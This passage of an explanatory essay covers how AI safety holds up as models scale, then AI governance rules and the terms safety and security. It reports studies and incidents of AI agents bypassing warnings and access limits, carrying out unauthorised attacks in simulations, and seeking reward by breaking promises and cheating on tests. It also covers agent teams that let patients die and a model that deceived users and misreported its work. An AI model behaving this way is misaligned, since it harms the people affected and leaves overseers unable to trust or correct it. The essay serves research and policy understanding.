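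The paper fits a line to these results: failure rate = 141.18 − 13.39 × log10(number of weights). Each tenfold increase in size cuts the failure rate by about 13 percentage points. Going from 10 million to 100 million weights lowers the rate as much as going from 100 million to a billion, but adds only a tenth as many weights. The line only summarizes the models tested. It would reach zero at about 35 billion weights, but that is no reason to expect a model of that size never to fail.

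Larger size helps language models with some changes of wording more than others. The test suite *FLUKE* (2025) makes small changes to questions, such as spelling mistakes or a different sentence structure, and scores how much each change disrupts a model's results, with higher scores meaning more disruption. On mathematics problems, spelling changes scored 10 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and 2 per cent for versions with 70 billion and 405 billion. Negation, where a small word such as "not" can reverse the meaning, remained difficult for the larger models, with scores of 22, 17 and 18 per cent from smallest to largest. The average over all 11 kinds of change was 10.4 per cent for the smallest model, 3.8 for the middle one and 5.4 for the largest, so the largest was, if anything, slightly less robust than the middle one.

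A larger model may seem more robust only because it is better at the task. A more recent experiment avoids this problem. Language models read text in short chunks, and *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) tested how they perform when a program splits the same text into unusual chunks. On mathematics problems in several languages, three models with 4 to 14 billion weights scored almost the same on normally split text, 44 to 45. With random splits, the smallest model's score dropped by 21.09 per cent and the largest model's by 16.21 per cent. Size therefore improved robustness while barely improving skill. Across all the tasks, most of the gain in robustness came from the step from 4 to 8 billion weights.

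New situations can also change how an agent behaves, as with the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin. OpenAI built some of its tests after training GPT-6 Astra, so the model could not have been trained on them. In one test, an agent encounters a warning or an access restriction during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI notes that even a test with no failures would not show that a model respects every restriction elsewhere. It is similarly cautious about a simulation based on its employees' coding work, because outside customers use the model differently.

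Astra did less well in a different set of new situations. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (the outside code that other programs rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Both findings can be true, because Astra may respect a visible warning more often than its predecessor and still overstep its authority more often in a situation that OpenAI's tests did not cover.

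## Does safe behaviour last as AI systems are scaled up?

Safe behaviour does not reliably last. Some failures have become much rarer in the newest models, while others have grown during training or appeared only when several agents worked together. A safety test measures one set of weights with certain tools and a certain amount of computation, and developers change all of these between releases.

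A weak model can pass a safety test because it lacks the skill to misbehave. An agent that can't find the file containing the online shop's tests can't rewrite them, so its clean record is no evidence of what a more skilled agent would do. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, Apollo Research gave a similar reason for moving its main effort from testing current models to studying how training shapes future ones. It argued that tests of today's models cannot show what the next generation will do.

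Developers scale AI systems in at least four ways. They train models with more weights, give them more reinforcement learning, let them use more computation for each answer, or have more agents work together. Each can affect safety differently.

### Pushing harder on an imperfect score

*Best-of-n sampling* is one way to spend more computation on an answer. A model writes n answers to the same question, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens as n grows when the reward model is imperfect.

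Human ratings are expensive, so they let a reward model with 6 billion weights play the part of the human judges. They used its preferences to train other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, and picked answers with those. Then they checked with the 6-billion-weight model whether the answers had really improved. True quality rose at first and later fell, and this formula fitted the results:

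R(d) = d(a − bd)

R is true quality, with the original model's average set to zero. The distance d measures how far the selected answers are from what the original model usually writes. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constant a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off.

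If a = 1 and b = 0.1, true quality at d = 2 is 2 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.6. It peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, drops back to 1.6 at d = 8 and reaches zero at d = 10, where the selected answers are no better than the original model's. The reward model's score can keep rising throughout, so developers who watch only that score will not notice the fall.

These values make the arithmetic easy but put the peak at a very high d. Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4, and the best of 60,000 gives about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take roughly 200 billion answers to each question. In the experiments, true quality could start to fall well before that.

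Simple random errors in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose its score is true quality plus noise, and both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point above average in true quality, and the other point is noise. Picking higher-scoring answers would always improve true quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise was of a different kind or another effect was involved. For example, a reward model might badly overrate unusual answers of a kind absent from its training data.

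Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers and then tested it on up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. Reinforcement learning needed a different formula, R(d) = d(a − b log d). True quality improved with larger reward models and with more data to train them. But the study used another reward model in place of humans, and its mistakes may differ from people's.

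*Direct alignment* methods train a model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that quality rises and then falls with these methods too. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted those results well, but one with the same form as the best-of-n formula fitted them about as well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the amount of preference data changes the curve. A developer with a new model and new data therefore still has to find where quality peaks.

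### More reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change what a model's behaviour depends on, as well as how well it scores. A *reward-seeking* model adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader (whatever process scores its output) rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, such a model can be impossible to tell apart from one that follows the developers' intentions.

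In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues found a way to separate the two. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing the work.

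The researchers did this with *checkpoints*, versions of OpenAI's o3 saved while it was being trained to be more capable. The table shows how often two of these checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Højmark and colleagues saw a similar upward trend across 14 coding tests, where the documents concerned style, such as using double quotation marks. When they set two other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become easier to influence with documents.

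Reward hacking seems to strengthen the tendency. Højmark and colleagues also measured gpt-oss-120b and a version of it that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat.

The o3 run included no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI released. The trend was also stronger on some tests than on others. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking on the early checkpoint, probably because they drew attention to honesty, so the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate alone. Some models also recognised the set-up as a test, and one chose what users preferred because it expected graders to reward that choice.

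Reward-seeking is harder to train away than the wrong goal in CoinRun, where agents pursuing that goal scored badly when developers moved the coin during training. A model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will score well wherever the coin is, so training won't correct its reward-seeking.

### How a habit spreads during training

A habit can spread even if the grader never checks for it. Suppose a model has four equally likely answers to a question, and the grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.75. In the simplified rule from the coin example, the push on each answer is its probability times the difference between its reward and the average:

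| Answer | Tone | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | confident | 1 | +0.0625 |
| Correct | confident | 1 | +0.0625 |
| Correct | hesitant | 1 | +0.0625 |
| Wrong | hesitant | 0 | −0.1875 |

The pushes on the confident answers add up to +0.125, and those on the hesitant ones to −0.125. Training therefore makes the model sound more confident, although the grader scores only correctness. The figure 0.125 is also the *covariance* between confidence and reward, a measure of how much the two vary together. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 answers to each, traits that varied with reward became more common and traits that varied inversely with it became rarer, even though none of these traits was part of the reward.

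A model's behaviour can change during training, so it matters when developers test it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of training a model, found that behaviour before reinforcement learning helps predict behaviour afterwards, but that the frequency of a behaviour can change dramatically. The developers made more accurate predictions when they used both how common a behaviour was at the start and how much higher it scored than the alternatives.

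In December 2026, researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a shared way to test arguments that people have so far made mostly in words. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups. It predicts, among other things, that more varied training with the same total computation favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

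For example, if 1,000 training attempts all involve one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can earn a reward in every attempt. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, each such trick can earn a reward in only 10 of them, while working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it takes over.

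If the prediction holds for leading models, developers face a trade-off, because variety is also the standard remedy for goals that fail in new situations. Researchers can't determine how bad the trade-off is from the framework alone, because they have to choose which traits to score and may not think of the one that matters.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

When a capable model fails, it may pursue the wrong goal consistently or it may just behave erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured which of these happens as models reason for longer and grow larger. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

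error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what Hägele and colleagues call *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10 and three models each answer four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
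|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 1 |

The model in the top row is wrong in the same way every time, as a system with a wrong goal might be. The one in the bottom row has just as large an error but no consistent direction. (For multiple-choice questions, the study used a version of this split that works with probabilities.)

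Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. Errors were more erratic on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers checked whether difficulty was the cause by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still substantially more erratic, although about equally accurate.

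Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced incoherence, as did combining several answers, so developers do not make a model erratic by letting it think. The worrying cases were when a model reasoned for an unusually long time without being set to do so.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions and tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

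Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. The evidence only partly supports this. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with a known right answer. Incoherence is also a proportion, so it can rise while both kinds of error fall. The late o3 checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time under one belief and 9 per cent under the other, which is a very consistent pattern. A rare but systematic failure could matter more than many random ones, especially if an attacker can trigger it.

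Extra computation also affects tests of dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the usual limit on an agent's computation changes its measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. A model that seems too weak to carry out a cyberattack under a low limit may therefore succeed under a higher one, even with the same weights.

### Teams of agents

Developers test most models one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in teams. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in consulting and software development. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical rules less closely.

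*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigates why. In one of its tasks, agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and an untreated case is fatal. The agents are told to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

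No program can both catch 95 per cent of sepsis cases and stay within the budget. The test has 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Catching 95 per cent means treating at least 27 people, which costs $144,500 (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500), or $1,445 per patient. Staying within the budget means treating at most 14, so at least half of the sepsis patients would die. The agents have to choose which goal to give up. The researchers compared the choice of a single agent with that of a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

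| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 point |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about −59 points |

The more capable models had larger gaps on this task, but not on every task. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the smallest gap on another. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from how a team behaved on different work.

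Much of the gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. A programmer agent that writes only one part of the program may never run the whole program on patient data, so it doesn't find out that the program misses cases. If it does find out, it may ignore the problem or treat it as another agent's job. Developers often want agents to stay within their assigned tasks, but here it meant that no agent looked out for the patients.

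Most of the obvious remedies were unreliable. Group chats partly helped with two of the models. Having agents review one another's work did not close the gap between teams and a single agent, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Combining two measures worked on every model. The manager first wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, then made one programmer responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any part of the code. The teams then did as well as a single agent, even in their worst runs.

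All five models came from Anthropic. Srinivasan and colleagues chose the sepsis task because earlier work had found a gap there. They also treated the single agent's choice as the right one, which is reasonable when lives are at stake but less clearly so in other conflicts between safety and cost.

### Are newer models better behaved?

On some measures, newer models behave much better than older ones. The security company Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each had a rate of 4.1 per cent. Several other companies' models had rates above 10 per cent. METR had found frequent cheating in an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

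The low rates of cheating may be due more to developers' efforts than to scale, since other companies' models are also large and still cheat often. Even at these rates, an agent with 1,000 opportunities to cheat would take about 8 of them at 0.8 per cent and 41 at 4.1 per cent.

Such scores probably carry over to real use to some extent. OpenAI found that models that did better on its test of whether agents respect warnings also tended to do better in real work, although the rates in the test and in real work differed.

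It is harder to know why the models improved. On its *Scheming research* page, Apollo Research asks whether models are becoming aligned or just getting better at doing what they believe their grader rewards. Low rates of cheating fit both explanations, because a reward-seeking model that expects a grader to punish cheating would also stop. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a model believes nobody is checking.

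Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says AI models are more likely to be fitness-seeking, meaning that they pursue reward or something similar, than to scheme towards a shared long-term goal. Fitness-seeking models are also easier to defend against at first, partly because separate copies generally don't share a goal. But Redwood Research expects them to pose an enormous risk of loss of control if they become far more capable than people.

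### Judging work that people could not do

All these methods need somebody to judge the result, which becomes harder as systems take on work that their overseers could not do themselves. Checking work is often easier than doing it, but some faults are hard for a non-expert to spot. A manager who can't program can see whether an online shop charges the right price for a discounted order, but not whether the new code also lets strangers read customers' addresses.

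If people reward what looks right to them, training can make a model more convincing without making it more correct, as in the experiment with human feedback that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes. Gao and colleagues' results on model size are mildly reassuring. When they trained a model with 6 billion weights instead of 1.2 billion against the same reward model, true quality peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model, so the larger model did not exploit the reward model's mistakes more. However, they compared only two sizes, and neither was larger than the model that stood in for the human judges, so the experiment did not test the difficult case of a system that is more capable than its judges.

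Overseers can get around part of the problem by watching how a system works as well as what it produces. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that asking a model to think aloud improves its abilities and moves more of the relevant computation into ordinary language, which people or other AI systems can read. An overseer who can't follow a complicated program might still notice a sentence in the model's reasoning about hiding an error from the user.

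Developers can't count on safe behaviour lasting. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based on interviews with 25 experts, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. It concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, Taylor (2026) counts more than twenty ways this could happen.

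Written reasoning is the most informative evidence at present, but it is at serious risk of being lost. Current systems also store memories and send messages to one another as text. Future ones might store memories as lists of numbers that people can't read, or keep changing their weights while in use, so that the model no longer exactly matches the one an auditor approved. People could still monitor a system's actions, but this works best when the harm is obvious from the action itself, such as deleting a company's backups. A subtle flaw in a research result is harder to spot. Methods for examining a model's internals are not yet mature enough to fill the gap.

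These are expert judgements about the period before AI fully automates AI research. The experts disagreed on important points, including whether models that reason without readable text will become dominant, and whether a model trained to be open with its overseers would stay that way in real use. Taylor personally thinks oversight is fairly good now, partly because today's conditions are easy. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, and preserve those properties when they design new systems.

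## What does governance add to the technical work?

Governance determines how much risk from AI is acceptable, who decides that, and who checks that developers stay within the limit. Test results can inform these decisions, but people have to make them. Rules can also keep a careful developer from losing business to a careless one, which better tests alone can't do.

Existing rules provide only part of what governance can add to the technical work. The EU, California and the White House all let developers set their own limits on risk, and differ mainly in who can challenge those limits.

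### A model that failed its tests

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

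None of these reasons involves a break-in or theft. That month, an OpenAI model got around its internet restrictions during training, but Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that it was not GPT-6.1 Astra.

The tests alone did not settle the question. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reprints a Wall Street Journal interview in which Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and having it keep working when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy" and more likely to overstep. Researchers can measure both tendencies, but somebody has to decide how much overstepping to accept in return for less laziness.

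In this case OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. It made a cautious choice, and the newspaper called such decisions rare. With a lower standard, the same scores could have led to a release.

### When caution costs money

Competition can make caution expensive. Suppose two companies have rival models ready, and three more months of testing would make each model safer. The table gives one company's profit in millions of euros.

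| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 100 | 50 |
| Company skips the tests | 130 | 80 |

The company earns 30 million more by skipping the tests, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip them and earn 80 million each, although each would have earned 100 million if both had tested. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. The public bears much of the extra risk.

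With a fine of 40 million, skipping the tests would bring in 90 million instead of 130 million, or 40 million instead of 80 million, so testing would pay better in both columns. But if inspectors caught only half of the companies that skipped, the average penalty would be 20 million, and skipping would pay better again. At that detection rate, the fine would have to exceed 60 million to make testing pay better. Enforcement therefore depends partly on technical research, because better methods of detecting violations make a given fine more effective.

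Real companies also care about their reputation and about lawsuits, so they sometimes choose caution despite competition. OpenAI, for example, shelved its model voluntarily. Still, Reuters reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called that month for the whole industry to slow development of the most advanced models, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk endorsed the idea. A company would have less need for its rivals to slow down if it could do so alone without being put at a disadvantage.

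### Does governance belong to AI safety?

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By that definition, a rule that makes companies test their models is a safety measure, just as a better filter is. The paper warned that evaluations alone would not be enough to make AI safe. It listed governance tools among the institute's possible research projects, including ways to verify that a system complies with the rules.

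People who prefer to keep the term technical can reply that governance and technical work need different evidence and different authority. An experiment can measure how often a filter fails, but whether that rate is acceptable depends on values, and researchers have no special right to choose those for everyone else. If the same people measure a risk and set the limit, they may be tempted to adjust the measurement to fit. A technical definition is also easier to apply. Toner and Acharya could count papers on robustness, whereas "governance" might cover anything from accident reports to export controls.

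The UK institute's original design took account of both views. It would study tools for governance, but it was not a regulator, would not declare any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. This division of labour is sensible because researchers can study rules as part of AI safety and still let people who answer to the public decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The EU's code of practice

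The EU's AI Act is binding, but companies can choose how to show that they comply. One way is to follow a voluntary code published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

That chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Its drafters assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The Act presumes that a model is risky if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the drafters warned that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

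The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to consider at least four dangers before releasing a model: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. For each one, the company must estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compare the model with measurable "risk tiers" it has defined in advance. For example, a company might set one tier at the point where a model can break into a well-defended network without human help.

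The company must also leave a safety margin, since tests can underestimate a model and safeguards can fail. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead.

Companies therefore set their own limits on acceptable risk, but they must justify them to the EU's AI Office in a report, normally by the day of release. They also need independent outside testers, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed or the company has searched for qualified testers and found none. The Commission's powers to demand information or recall a model were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

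The code has separate commitments for safety and security:

| | Safety measures | Security measures |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | make the model's behaviour and use acceptably safe | prevent theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release |
| Examples | filtering training data, blocking harmful answers, giving access to vetted users first | encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy, checking employees' backgrounds |
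| If the developer publishes the weights | still apply | end |

Safety measures protect people from what the model does, while security measures protect the model from theft and tampering. Resistance to jailbreaks is therefore a safety measure in the code, even though a jailbreak is a deliberate attack. The distinction also explains why security measures no longer apply once anyone can download the weights. Nor do they apply to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

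Security also has a more concrete target. A company must name the attackers it intends to withstand, including outsiders with no government behind them. The code describes these outsiders as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. There is no comparable figure for how dangerous a model may be. Samwald and colleagues use "risk modelling" instead of the security term "threat modelling" when they describe how a risk might lead to harm.

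When something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure: 2 days
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights: 5 days
- a death: 10 days
- serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights: 15 days

The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. The deadline is shorter for a breach than for a death, even though a death is worse. This may be because an attack could still be going on, so other organisations need a quick warning.

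### California's incident reports

California's SB 53 was the first US state law aimed specifically at the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, as the California Legislature (2025) explains in its analysis of the bill. The law defines four kinds of incident:

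- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

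The legal term "safety incident" covers both the theft of model weights, which is a classic security problem, and deception by a model, which is a classic safety problem. A company therefore can't use it to decide which team should handle the problem.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. As a result, the theft of a model's weights does not count if nobody gets hurt, but a model's deception of its developer can count even without injury. The EU's code requires a report of a serious theft of weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

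The narrower rule saves the state from handling reports of breaches that cause no harm. However, a developer can't get stolen weights back, and the thief may not use them for months. If someone then uses the copy to hurt people, the developer must report the incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a warning would have been most useful before anyone was hurt.

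### The White House Accord

The US government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control:

- controls within the company that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
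- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The controls must cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. None of the four layers mentions protecting a model's weights from theft. So the Accord is mostly about safety, though much of its language comes from security.

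CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports deadlines that the White House announced on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" for the board committee to have met. These deadlines are for setting up an oversight system, and a company could meet all of them without showing that any of its models is safe.

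Outside auditors are an improvement on companies assessing their own work. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could solve this problem. However, each company still hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too strict.

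In June 2026 Trump ordered a separate, voluntary system for government review of advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported in August that the government was not publishing the rules. In September a coalition letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Trump to release them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published test of weapons knowledge could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass it. But without the general criteria, outsiders can't tell whether the limits are strict or whether every company faces the same ones.

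The three sets of rules give different answers to the questions that technical research leaves open:

| | EU code | SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | voluntary way to comply with a binding law | binding state law | voluntary promise |
| Who sets the limit on risk? | the company, which must justify it to the AI Office | the company, which must publish its framework | the company |
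| Who checks? | outside testers and the AI Office | the state, helped by protected whistleblowers | an auditor the company hires |
| Maximum fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | none |

In the example of the two rivals, a fine worked only if it cost a company more than it gained by skipping the tests. A fine set as a percentage of turnover can be that large even for a very large company, but a fine of a million dollars probably can't, so SB 53 depends more on publicity and whistleblowers. The Accord depends on reputation and on the possibility that Congress will pass a law if the companies break their word.

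### How safety institutes lost the word "safety"

Governments have also changed the names of the organisations that test AI. When the UK founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it defined AI security separately, as the protection of AI systems against attackers, but the institute was to work on both safety and security. Its four priorities for evaluation were AI abilities that could help criminals or other attackers; effects on society, including biased answers, discrimination and damage to democracy; the safety and security of the systems themselves; and loss of control.

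In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes his promise that the institute's work "won't change", but also says that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would gain a new team for criminal misuse. Ten days later, in the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name reflected the priorities the institute had "always" had.

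That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 plan, which made bias an explicit priority. Kyle moved responsibility for bias to other parts of his department, so the government did not abandon the issue, but the institute's official remit narrowed.

The AI Security Institute kept working on misaligned models after it changed its name. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) cited the warning in that year's *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Since then, the institute's researchers have rebuilt Anthropic's experiment on reward hacking, studied how human oversight might erode and tested whether OpenAI's models carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. All of this work would have fitted the institute's old name. Its current mission statement, which uses neither "safety" nor "security", is to give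 governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to develop and test ways to reduce them.

In June 2025, the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet national security became central to the center's work, which includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and assessing foreign AI. In September 2025, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The evaluation measured how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak the models, which is ordinary robustness research, but also how often the models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's narratives.

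The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had begun work in 2024, also dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The emphasis at government summits on AI shifted away from safety too. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which focused heavily on safety, with the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which stressed security and voluntary measures by industry.

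### Whose security?

In these new names and declarations, "security" often means national security, the protection of a country and its people. AI security, as the UK defined it in 2023, means protecting the AI system itself. Kyle's main examples in 2025 were threats to the public from people using AI to develop chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse.

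An incident can involve one meaning of "security" without the other. If a thief steals customers' messages from a small company's chatbot, AI security has failed, but the nation is hardly threatened. If a terrorist gets help from a model whose developer never built any safeguards, national security is at stake even though nobody has attacked the AI system.

The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* covers cyber risks *to* AI and sets aside both safety and the cyber risks that *come from* AI. The word "security" alone leaves this distinction unclear, so an official who reads that a model has passed a "security evaluation" needs to know whether the testers tried to steal the model, tried to make it misbehave, or asked it to help attack someone else.

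### One word for both

Some languages make the confusion harder to avoid because they use one word for both safety and security. German uses *Sicherheit* for both. In Chinese, *anquan* appears in both *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). In Russian, *bezopasnost* appears in both *pozharnaya bezopasnost* (fire safety) and *natsionalnaya bezopasnost* (national security).

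A word-for-word Chinese translation would give the UK institute the same name before and after February 2025, so readers could miss a political decision that made headlines in English. To show the change, a translator would have to choose a narrower word for security, such as *anbao*, which suggests guarding something.

Translating into English causes the opposite problem, because the translator must choose a meaning that the original may have left open. In September 2024 a Chinese committee for cybersecurity standards published a framework for governing the *anquan* of AI. Its English title is *AI Safety Governance Framework*, but it covers attacks on models and the theft of their data as well as unreliable answers and misuse. "AI Security Governance Framework" would have been equally accurate, and might have led English-speaking readers to expect a document about hacking.

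Speakers of Chinese and Russian can distinguish safety from security by adding a word. Chinese engineers call protection against dangerous malfunctions *gongneng anquan* ("functional safety") and the protection of information *xinxi anquan* ("information security"). Diplomats can similarly replace a vague promise to "ensure AI *anquan*" with a specific one, such as a promise to protect a model's weights from theft or to test whether a model obeys an order to stop. These specific promises mean much the same in every language.

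## How does AI safety differ from security practice?

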